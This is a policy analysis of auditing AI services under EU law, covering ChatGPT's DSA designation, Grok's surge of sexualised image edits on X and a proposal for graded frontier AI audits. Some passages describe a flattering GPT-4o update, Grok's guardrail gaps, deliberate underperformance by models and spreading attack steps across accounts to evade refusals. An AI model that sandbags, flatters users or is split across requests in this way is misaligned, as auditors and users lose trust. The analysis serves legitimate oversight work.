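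Neither pilot let outsiders connect a fault in an application to an earlier test of the underlying model. AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025) shows why this matters. The firm AIDX attacked a Malaysian customer-service chatbot and found its attack success rate hard to interpret without a baseline. If 10% of attacks succeed against a chatbot and 30% succeed against the model alone, the chatbot's filters are probably helping. If only 2% succeed against the model alone, something in the product has made it easier to attack. The deployer needs to know which case applies, because in the second it probably needs to change its own instructions or data.

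ARIA came closer to linking its results, because annotators answered several of the same questions at all three levels. A developer could take a complaint from field testing and check whether the script had produced the same fault. NIST could extend this by also running the script on the bare model and recording the exact versions of the model and the application.

Both pilots were voluntary, so even a company with hundreds of millions of users could have stayed out. Neither audited a frontier model in mass use. The applications in Singapore's pilot mostly served staff, usually with a person checking the output, and ARIA tested chatbots on three narrow tasks.

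## ChatGPT under two European laws, one for the model and one for the service

In the European Union, OpenAI has legal duties for both the models behind ChatGPT and the service itself, whereas NIST and the AI Verify Foundation could only invite companies to take part. The AI Act governs the models, mainly through tests and reports by the developer. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms and search engines, will require OpenAI to pay for an independent audit of ChatGPT every year. The EU adopted the DSA in 2022, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the audit rules do not mention the tests that the AI Act now requires.

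### Duties for the model

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained the power to enforce them by requesting information, demanding access to a model or ordering a recall (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The code of practice turns these duties into a procedure, in a chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Companies may comply in other ways, but OpenAI signed the code. A signatory works through roughly these steps:

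1. Before it releases or significantly updates a model, it works out how the model could cause serious harm and designs evaluations to match.
2. It also has independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless an exemption applies.
3. It estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, and adds safeguards where necessary.
4. It sends a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report gives the results and the company's reasons for considering the release acceptable.
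5. After release, it monitors the model, reports serious incidents, and uses what it learns in its next risk analysis.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered this far more demanding than industry practice at the time. But according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can do without the outside evaluators if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The first exemption depends partly on comparing benchmark scores, which can miss important changes. For example, the flattering version of GPT-4o did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations.

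The code also focuses on a few extreme risks. The Next Web's *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (2026) lists them as nuclear and biological weapons, loss of control over models, autonomous hacking and large-scale manipulation. The risk of a chatbot making some users emotionally dependent would probably not count as one of them.

### How a chatbot became a search engine

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. ChatGPT's search feature had 11.2 million monthly users there in October 2024 and 41.3 million in the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. In October 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million. The Commission then took most of a year to decide what kind of service ChatGPT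 was.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's latest user figure was then 159.1 million, and it has since risen to 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service", which meets the definition because it responds to prompts partly by searching the web. Before the decision, a Commission source told Agence Europe that the classification would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

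The alternative was to call ChatGPT a platform. The Next Web argues that this would have given OpenAI an advantage, because platforms have some protection from liability for what their users post. OpenAI might then have claimed the same protection for text generated by its own model. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) had argued for treating ChatGPT as both a search engine and a platform. They point out that it resembles a platform because users can build and share "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT for particular tasks.

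From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the systemic risks of the service, submit to audits, set up an independent compliance team, and give researchers access to data. It must also publish an archive of its advertisements. OpenAI had announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe weeks before the designation. Breaches can bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of one large platform's compliance costs that range from $150 million to €260 million a year.

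### Whether the law covers chat without search

OpenAI counts only people who use search, but the Commission named ChatGPT as a whole in its notice. According to The Next Web, citing Politico, a request for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The Commission had not published its full decision when these reports appeared in early September.

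Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said that its strongest obligations do not cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and addictive design. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor in Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part publisher of its own content. Its role as a publisher causes the most legal difficulty. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* points out that the DSA applies only to intermediary services, which mainly carry or store what other people produce.

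There are also good arguments for wider coverage. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) suggests that the chat function could be one of these. It also mentions a precedent against wider coverage, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages.

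The comparison with Snapchat seems weak, because Snapchat has separate functions for private messages and published posts. In ChatGPT, the same model writes answers with and without search in the same conversation, and it can start a search on its own. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of prompts. If each prompt independently had that chance, about 95% of five-prompt conversations would include a search (1 − 0.54⁵). The real share is surely lower because searches cluster in certain conversations, but an auditor who wanted to exclude ordinary chat would still have to divide up a great many conversations. For example, a user might ask for a therapist nearby, which requires a search, and then spend an hour telling ChatGPT about hearing voices.

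Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that even a model without web access works as a search engine, since it learned from much of the internet and people ask it the same questions. This stretches the definition too far, because a model that cannot open a website does not search all websites, even in principle. And recital 119 of the AI Act, which they quote, describes chatbots that search the web and then combine the results.

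The flattering GPT-4o update shows why the scope matters. A person can tell ChatGPT that they have stopped taking their medication and get a dangerous reply without ChatGPT running a search. Under the narrow reading, an auditor would not have to examine such a conversation. Under the broad reading, the conversation would be relevant because the DSA's systemic risks include serious harm to people's mental well-being. The AI Act might not fill this gap. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Politico that the Act's guidance focuses more on existential risks than on fundamental rights.

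### What the auditor has to do

Under Article 37 of the DSA, OpenAI chooses and pays its auditor, and the audit must cover every duty the DSA imposes on the service. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the audit should work.

OpenAI must first check that the auditor is independent. A firm cannot audit ChatGPT if it has provided other services related to the same matters in the previous year. These services include advice on internal controls and even a one-off test of content moderation for the company's own compliance work. Subcontractors must be independent too. A firm that evaluated OpenAI's models under the AI Act might therefore be ineligible to audit ChatGPT for related risks. This sensibly stops a firm from reviewing its own work, but it means the auditor has to rely on documents to learn what the evaluators found.

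The auditor gets far more access than most outside testers. Before the audit begins, OpenAI must describe the internal controls it uses for each duty, along with all past and present measurements and the benchmarks it judges itself by. It must then provide any data, staff, premises and test environments the auditor needs, and it may not influence the auditor's choice of methods.

The auditor has to reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. This begins with an estimate of three risks. Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind breaks the rule, control risk is the chance that the company's own controls do not catch the problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it as well. The regulation gives no formula, but accountants often multiply the three:

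audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose the first two are 50% and 40%, and the auditor will accept a 5% risk of wrongly approving the company. The auditor's own checks can then miss a problem at most 25% of the time, since 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. If the company's controls are worthless, the limit falls to 10%, so the auditor has to test much more.

The regulation requires auditors to test the company's internal controls for every duty and to analyse other evidence of compliance, such as logs and records. It requires them to test the algorithms directly only if they have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary. According to the recitals, which explain the rules, auditors of chat functions based on large language models should start with the company's controls and, especially if those controls are weak, combine several methods, including tests in simulated environments.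 The recitals also allow auditors to attack a system or try to reproduce the company's accuracy figures.

Any sample has to represent the whole audited period and account for changes to the service, personalisation and vulnerable groups. This would matter for a failure like the GPT-4o update, because a version in use for four days would supply only about 11 of 1,000 conversations drawn evenly from a year. An auditor with a full list of versions could take a larger sample from those days.

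For each duty, the auditor reaches one of three conclusions:

- "positive" if the company complied;
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements;
- "negative" if it did not comply.

A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so the opinion is not very informative. A company that published one report late gets the same result as one that failed to protect children. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion with enough confidence, the report must explain why.

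OpenAI then has a month to write an "audit implementation report" responding to the recommendations. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead. The Commission receives both reports but treats the audit as only one source of evidence, so a positive opinion does not protect the company from an investigation.

### When the public could see the first audit

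The company's duties and its first audited period both begin four months after the European Commission notifies it of its designation. The auditor then has up to a year to finish the report. According to the Commission's guidance on audit reports, the company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. OpenAI must therefore publish within 19 months (4 + 12 + 3) of notification, or by around the end of March 2028. It could publish sooner if the auditor finishes early.

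| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| October 2025 | OpenAI reports 120.4 million users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties for models |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT under the DSA |
| About 1 January 2027 | The stricter DSA duties and the first audited period begin |
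| About 1 January 2028 | Latest date for the auditor to finish the first report |
| About 1 February 2028 | Latest date for OpenAI's reply, if it gets the report on that last day |
| About 1 April 2028 | Latest date for publication |

The first 19 services followed the same schedule. The Commission designated them in April 2023, their audits were due about 16 months later, and the reports came out at the end of 2024. A court challenge would not necessarily delay the process. Amazon got a temporary exemption from publishing its advertising archive while it contested its designation, but the Court of Justice overturned the exemption (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

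OpenAI's first risk assessment is due when the duties begin. The Commission's guidance encourages companies to publish that assessment, but requires publication only from the following year. If OpenAI keeps making major releases about every 110 days, it will release roughly five more models between the designation and the deadline for publishing the audit. Some of the audit's findings about model behaviour will then be out of date, though it may still reveal weaknesses in how OpenAI makes decisions.

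### Where the two sets of documents could meet

| Document | Law | Who writes it | Who receives it | When | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model report | AI Act, through the code | OpenAI | AI Office | At release, with later updates | A summary, if needed to manage the risks |
| Serious incident report | AI Act | OpenAI | AI Office | After an incident | Not required |
| Reports on risks and safeguards | DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | OpenAI | Commission and Irish regulator | Yearly; also a risk assessment before certain new features | Yes, with redactions |
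| Audit report | DSA, Article 37 | Independent auditor | OpenAI, then both regulators | Yearly | Yes, with redactions |
| Audit implementation report | DSA, Article 37 | OpenAI | Both regulators | Within a month of the recommendations | Yes, with redactions |

The model report could save the auditor a lot of work. The code covers the risk of large-scale manipulation, and the DSA covers the risk of harm to elections. If the model report describes a test of political persuasion, the auditor could repeat it in ChatGPT with search and memory switched on. A worse result would suggest that something in the product made the model more manipulative. The auditor could also check that the model in the report is the one that answered users during the audited year.

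Auditors could also use OpenAI's forecasts from simulated conversations. The forecast for emotional reliance on GPT-5.4 was far too low, so an auditor could check whether OpenAI used that forecast or the real rate in its DSA risk assessment.

But no rule requires OpenAI to give the auditor its model reports as such, though it must hand over the measurements of its controls for each DSA duty. If it cites a model test in its DSA risk assessment, the auditor will see the result as supporting evidence. Otherwise the auditor has to know that the test exists, ask for it and argue that the audit requires it. The DSA also does not oblige OpenAI to put audit findings into its next model report, although the code expects it to learn from its monitoring after release.

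Article 34 requires a new risk assessment before a company deploys features likely to have a critical impact on the risks. If a new model counts as such a feature, OpenAI will have to assess the model and the service at about the same time, and some of the work could overlap. It is unclear whether a model update alone would count.

The Commission will be able to compare the documents. Under the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, the AI Office also supervises AI systems that are very large search engines or form part of one, with some exceptions, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Such a comparison would not help an auditor who is still choosing what to test. The audit rules already require a written agreement on how the auditor can request data, so OpenAI and its auditor could name the model reports and evaluation results in that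 agreement without any change in the law.

### What outside researchers could check

Article 40 lets researchers who pass a vetting procedure request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's safeguards work. Others, including researchers at non-profit organisations, can use publicly accessible data from the service. This public data will probably reveal little about ChatGPT, because most conversations are private.

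Vetted access could be much more useful. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask for the real rates of several kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and use them to check forecasts from WildChat, a check that only OpenAI can do at present. They might need only totals, though they would then have to rely on OpenAI's graders. Because of the dispute over scope, OpenAI could also refuse to provide data on chats that it considers outside the DSA.

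### How well the audits have worked elsewhere

OpenAI's auditor will find few good examples in the first round of DSA audits. Holznagel (2025) examined most of the reports, many of them by the four largest accounting firms, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*. In the Facebook audit, the accounting firm EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions, including those on assessing and reducing systemic risks. EY explained that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have significant contrary evidence.

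Holznagel points out that the DSA makes no exception for matters under investigation, and that an investigation makes an audit more useful. Still, an auditor may understandably not want to approve a company shortly before a regulator finds it in breach. Another firm, FTI Consulting, audited X's risk assessments despite an open investigation, and reported that it had seen no evidence that the assessments were robust and effective. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), which FTI wrote, also omits any obligation for which there was too little evidence to give any assurance.

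Holznagel also objects that auditors avoided deciding what the law requires. EY used the DSA's wording as its criteria, added Facebook's own definitions where they existed, and agreed in its contract not to give legal interpretations. The auditors have some excuse, since the delegated regulation tells them to base their criteria on information about the company's benchmarks. Holznagel replies that this instruction can only cover methods of measurement, because otherwise auditors would be checking whether a company obeys its own version of the law. If OpenAI decided that a reminder to take a break was enough to prevent emotional dependency, an auditor who accepted that definition would only have to confirm that the reminder appeared.

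The auditors' treatment of algorithms would be an even greater problem for ChatGPT. In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". KPMG did much the same for TikTok, and Deloitte for LinkedIn. EY explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may introduce human biases, but these risks seem more like reasons to test the algorithms. Even with this disclaimer, an auditor of YouTube can examine complaint forms, terms of service and moderation decisions, whereas an audit of ChatGPT would exclude nearly all of its answers to users.

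Auditors could defend their limited testing by noting that the regulation requires them to test algorithms directly only where they have reasonable doubts. Holznagel thinks published research and whistleblower reports already give auditors such doubts about recommendation algorithms. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update should be enough to justify testing ChatGPT for flattery.

Later audits have covered more. Five of the seven large platforms that signed a code of conduct on hate speech included the results in their 2025 audits, according to Compact, which also expected a code on disinformation to enter the following round. X (2025) published an audit with an appendix listing the auditor's tests, their timing and their results. Auditors sometimes reject a client's reasoning. Pornhub argued in 2026 that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites, but its auditor, FTI,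 rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

Generative AI now appears throughout the companies' risk assessments. Google added the risks of people turning to AI when thinking about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots. AliExpress, an online marketplace, reported that AI had made fake reviews harder to detect. X acknowledged that AI makes intimate images cheaper to fake, but mostly discussed material made elsewhere. The Commission, however, was investigating sexual images made by X's own chatbot, Grok.

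These examples come from the companies' own assessments, and an auditor would have to check whether they are complete. TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether this covers all such videos on the platform. An auditor could draw a random sample of unlabelled videos and estimate how many the system had missed. If 50 of 1,000 were AI-generated, the true share among unlabelled videos would probably be between 4% and 7%, which would be much more informative about TikTok's labelling than the total number of labelled videos.

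Better criteria would make such tests easier to judge. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies now compare their procedures with them. The Commission could publish similar guidelines for chatbots, specifying, for example, which conversations about self-harm a company should test and how often. Without them, OpenAI's first auditor will have to devise its own standards or rely on OpenAI's.

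## Grok's image editing on X, a new function on an already audited platform

The social network X had been through two yearly audits under the DSA when its chatbot, Grok, began producing huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owned X at the time. Users can ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph in someone's post, and Grok posts the result as a public reply. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to sexualise photographs of women and children.

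### The surge and X's response

Requests to Grok soared on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days. According to SpaceDaily, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, linked the surge to the launch of an image-editing feature on X.

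Musk initially denied that there was a problem, according to heise online's *Analyses*. On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January X said it would stop everyone from using Grok's account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. X blocked such edits to photographs worldwide but blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

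Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private.

### How many images were sexualised

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced in 11 days. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives these counts and CCDH's estimates for all the images, which come from multiplying each share by the total:

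- all sexualised images: 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million
- those showing children: 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000

Sampling error adds little uncertainty to the larger estimate, which would probably be within about 30,000 of the true number if the tool had labelled every image correctly. The estimate for children rests on only 101 cases, so its range, roughly 19,000 to 28,000, is proportionally wider. It is also more sensitive to labelling mistakes. If the tool had wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other images and nobody had checked, about half of the 101 cases would have been false alarms.

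CCDH's definition of a sexualized image matters more for interpreting its estimate than its sampling does. CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, along with more explicit material. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not look at users' requests, so the three million include pictures of people who never existed. The estimate does not measure how many images showed real people who had not consented.

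Two other counts used different definitions. Conger and colleagues had one AI model find images of women and another judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud counted people in minimal attire.

| Count | Images examined | Period | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |
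| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |

Bouchaud classed 81% of the people in minimal attire as women, which would make women in minimal attire about 43% of the total. That is close to the New York Times figure, although the periods and definitions differ. Even the lowest estimate, 1.8 million images of women in nine days, is too high to attribute to a few users finding a loophole.

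CCDH also found that, on 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X. Some images remained available through direct links after X deleted the posts.

### What X had assessed beforehand

In its August 2025 risk assessment, X (2025) said it had a process for assessing functions with a critical impact before launch, as the DSA requires, and that all products went through safety checks before release. But the assessment covered July 2024 to June 2025, so it is not evidence that X applied the process to the image-editing feature, which launched months later.

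X treated generative AI mainly as an outside trend and said its rules applied to AI-generated material as they did to other material. It rated the inherent risk of child sexual abuse material as high and its own controls as "managed", meaning well defined and regularly reviewed. X multiplied the two scores and got a low remaining risk, which fell in the lowest of its three priority tiers.

Some of those controls were poorly suited to Grok. X compares uploads with digital fingerprints of abusive images that others already identified, and had added a similar system for intimate images shared without consent. A picture Grok has just made has no fingerprint in any database. X also listed tools for detecting new material but redacted parts of the description, so outsiders cannot judge how well those tools would have worked on Grok's output.

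Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle argues that X should have included it because Grok is either part of X's service or a "related system". That seems right for the Grok account that posts replies on X, since its images appear in the same feeds as everyone else's, but it is less clear for the private app.

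Readers therefore cannot tell from X's risk reports whether xAI tested its image model, Aurora, for requests of this kind. Grok typically refused to make nude images but complied when users asked for revealing clothes, so a test that asked only for nudity could have produced a reassuring score.

The claims about xAI's safeguards are more disputed. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. People suing xAI allege that it left out industry-standard guardrails, and xAI has also been accused of training a model on child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The number of images suggests that the safeguards were inadequate but does not establish why. Dated records of the tests and the launch decision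 would help show what xAI and X knew.

### What the auditors had examined

X's first audit, by FTI Consulting, covered 24 August 2023 to 23 August 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). FTI found that X had broken its duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes the gaps FTI identified, including in how X analysed the influence of its recommendation algorithms and moderation. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but did not give FTI the document.

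X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was still investigating, that the law was unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired another auditor, BDO. Changing auditors is legal, and some other European rules require it to protect independence. But BDO belonged to an industry group that had advised auditors not to judge matters under investigation, so X could expect a less critical report on the duties FTI had found it breached.

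BDO's audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. In the report, which X published, BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions because of the Commission's proceedings. One of these provisions contains the duty to assess new functions before launch. BDO labelled its overall opinion "negative" because of the missing conclusions, and said it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". A reader could easily mistake the "negative" label for a finding that X had failed.

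BDO did reach a positive conclusion about X's board, finding from interviews and documents that the board had devoted enough time to risk management and taken an active part in decisions about it. But nobody judged whether X had assessed the risks properly.

BDO's audit period ended six months before the surge. If X kept to the same audit schedule, the auditor covering December 2025 would have reported around September 2026, about eight months after X restricted the function.

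An earlier audit could still have helped by testing how X decides whether a new function needs an assessment. The auditor could have picked several recent launches and asked who made each decision and on what evidence. Albert found that the first audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies for making this decision. But the auditors did not say whether any particular launch should have had an assessment, which would have required them to decide what "critical impact" means.

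### The Commission's investigation and the earlier fine

The European Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is also examining whether X separately assessed Grok's functions before deploying them and sent the Commission that assessment. The Commission said the risks seemed to have materialised. An official told reporters that X's fixes had not convinced the Commission, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

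In January, X said it remained committed to safety and had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Neither X nor xAI answered questions from Conger and colleagues.

The case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about its possible consequences, and the Commission could take a long time to decide it. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on the day Vergnolle's article appeared (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Preliminary findings are not a final decision, because the company can still inspect the file and reply. If auditors continue to avoid matters under investigation, a slow case could keep Grok out of several yearly audits.

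In a separate case, the Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, before the surge, for deceptive design, poor transparency about advertising and restrictions on researchers' access to data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and data access, with an external audit to check the changes. The Board for Digital Services, which advises the Commission, had considered the audit measures insufficient, according to CDE Almería. The United States has said it will join Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

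Under the plan, X agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to stop banning them by contract from scraping it, according to the European Commission. These changes could make the next incident easier to measure. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 for collecting data from X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when CCDH published its Grok estimates.

### What public posting added

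A test of the image model can measure how often it complies with a harmful request. The number of harmful images on the platform also depends on how many people ask:

harmful images posted = harmful requests × share of requests the model fulfils

Suppose the model fulfils 60% of requests for harmful images. It would post 6,000 of these images a day if it received 10,000 requests and 84,000 if it received 140,000, but its test score would be the same. On X, users already had other people's photographs in front of them and could see from each public reply what to ask for. The person in the photograph and their followers might also see the result under that person's post. A test of Aurora alone would not measure any of these effects.

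X could have tested the whole function with a small group of users first. At the rates CCDH later found, staff who inspected 600 of the resulting images would have expected about 390 to be sexualised, and would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one that appeared to show a child. A trial might have produced a lower share of such images, because much of the surge came after Musk's post and users were copying one another. X would therefore also have needed to monitor the daily number of images after launch and have someone ready to switch the function off. Volume averaged 14 times its earlier level, so even a crude alarm would very probably have gone off well before 8 January.

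As with OpenAI and ChatGPT, the same company controlled the model and the platform, so xAI's testers and X's risk assessors could have shared their results. The assessors needed to know which requests Aurora would fulfil, and the testers needed to know that the edited images would appear as public replies to other people's photographs.

Evaluators and auditors would need to exchange results again after a fix. Grok's app and website still produced sexual images after X introduced restrictions, so X had probably put a block around the model, Aurora, instead of changing it. If so, retesting Aurora alone would have shown no improvement, and testing Grok's account on X would have missed what the app could still do.

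## A proposal for graded audits of whole AI companies

An audit of Grok only on X would have given an incomplete picture of its maker. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal that Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, would make a lead auditor responsible for auditing the whole company. The auditor would use confidential information to check the developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. The proposal covers developers that keep their models' weights private and whose models are at most a year behind the best.

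Brundage and colleagues also want each audit graded from 1 to 4 to show how far outsiders can rely on it. Several co-authors work for organisations that already test models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties well, but their employers would gain work if the proposal were adopted.

### Four areas of risk

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- **Intentional misuse:** someone uses a system to do harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or make fake intimate images.
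- **Unintended behaviour:** a system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as deleting important files.
- **Information security:** someone steals a model's weights or users' data, or sabotages a model.
- **Emergent social phenomena:** harm grows out of the way people and AI interact, as with emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm.

Grok's images of real people belong mainly to the first area, and the flattering version of GPT-4o to the fourth. To check the list, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The four areas covered every one that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. The researchers deliberately left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

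Other frameworks cover the fourth area least. According to the paper's comparison, companies' own safety policies and the EU's code of practice cover it only partly, and the new laws in California and New York don't cover it at all.

### Why the auditor examines the whole company

An auditor can assess one part of a company correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen.

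First, a developer runs many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and versions for particular customers, and the auditor may examine only the safest one. Second, staff can change the product without changing the model by editing its hidden instructions, loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Third, a system can be unsafe even when each part seems safe. For example, a model that refuses to plan a cyberattack may still help with each harmless-looking step if the attacker spreads the steps over several accounts. Finally, a company that secures its public API may still protect its model weights poorly, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

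The auditor therefore examines the company's models and the products around them, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a large amount of unexplained computing could mean that the company has trained a model it has not disclosed. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what pressure they were under, helps the auditor decide how much to trust it. Brundage and colleagues do not think an internal audit team of the kind Schuett recommends is independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own.

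The proposal gives no method for combining the findings into an overall judgment, for example when a company has excellent filters but poor protection for its model weights. It calls for research on a safety case for a whole organisation, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the organisation's risks are acceptable.

### The four levels

The grades are called AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs and dates below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

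| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years, with continuous access | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

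At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system through an API. The company lets the auditor try several versions, read the model's reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. It also supplies an overview of its safeguards and written statements about how it trained the model. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, does some red teaming and interviews a few key people, but largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them.

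This can reveal an obvious failure, such as a model that readily writes working attack code, but is unlikely to reveal an ability that takes great skill to bring out or a safety procedure that staff ignore. An auditor could fairly conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular danger. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not call this an audit. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its models among the first examples.

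At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers directly. It gets grey-box access to several systems and can remove every safeguard. The company provides samples of its training and testing logs, its safety cases, records of past incidents, and the minutes or checklists behind its release decisions. The auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations, checks whether a model is deliberately underperforming, and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use.

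Interviews with staff in different departments show whether people follow the written rules. The auditor still has to assume that the samples are representative and that nobody is hiding anything.

At AAL-3, auditors may examine any system or decision, with white-box access to every model, and they follow major decisions as the company makes them. Several accredited firms work together for years, and someone other than the company pays them. The auditors also check how the company used its computing power. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, which provide 9 million chip-days over 90 days, and its records account for 8.6 million. The auditors must then find out whether the other 400,000 chip-days were idle or used for a secret training run. This level should catch most concealment, provided that the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent.

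AAL-4 is for cases where the company, or even a government, might be trying hard to cheat. Several separately chosen teams make unannounced inspections, check tamper-evident logs and take apart samples of the hardware to look for interference. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. A completely new method of evasion could still succeed despite these measures. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AAL-4, for example, to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

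For now, they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. As an illustration, they suggest counting a company as leading if, in the past year, it has produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. They also want these companies to try out the two higher levels early.

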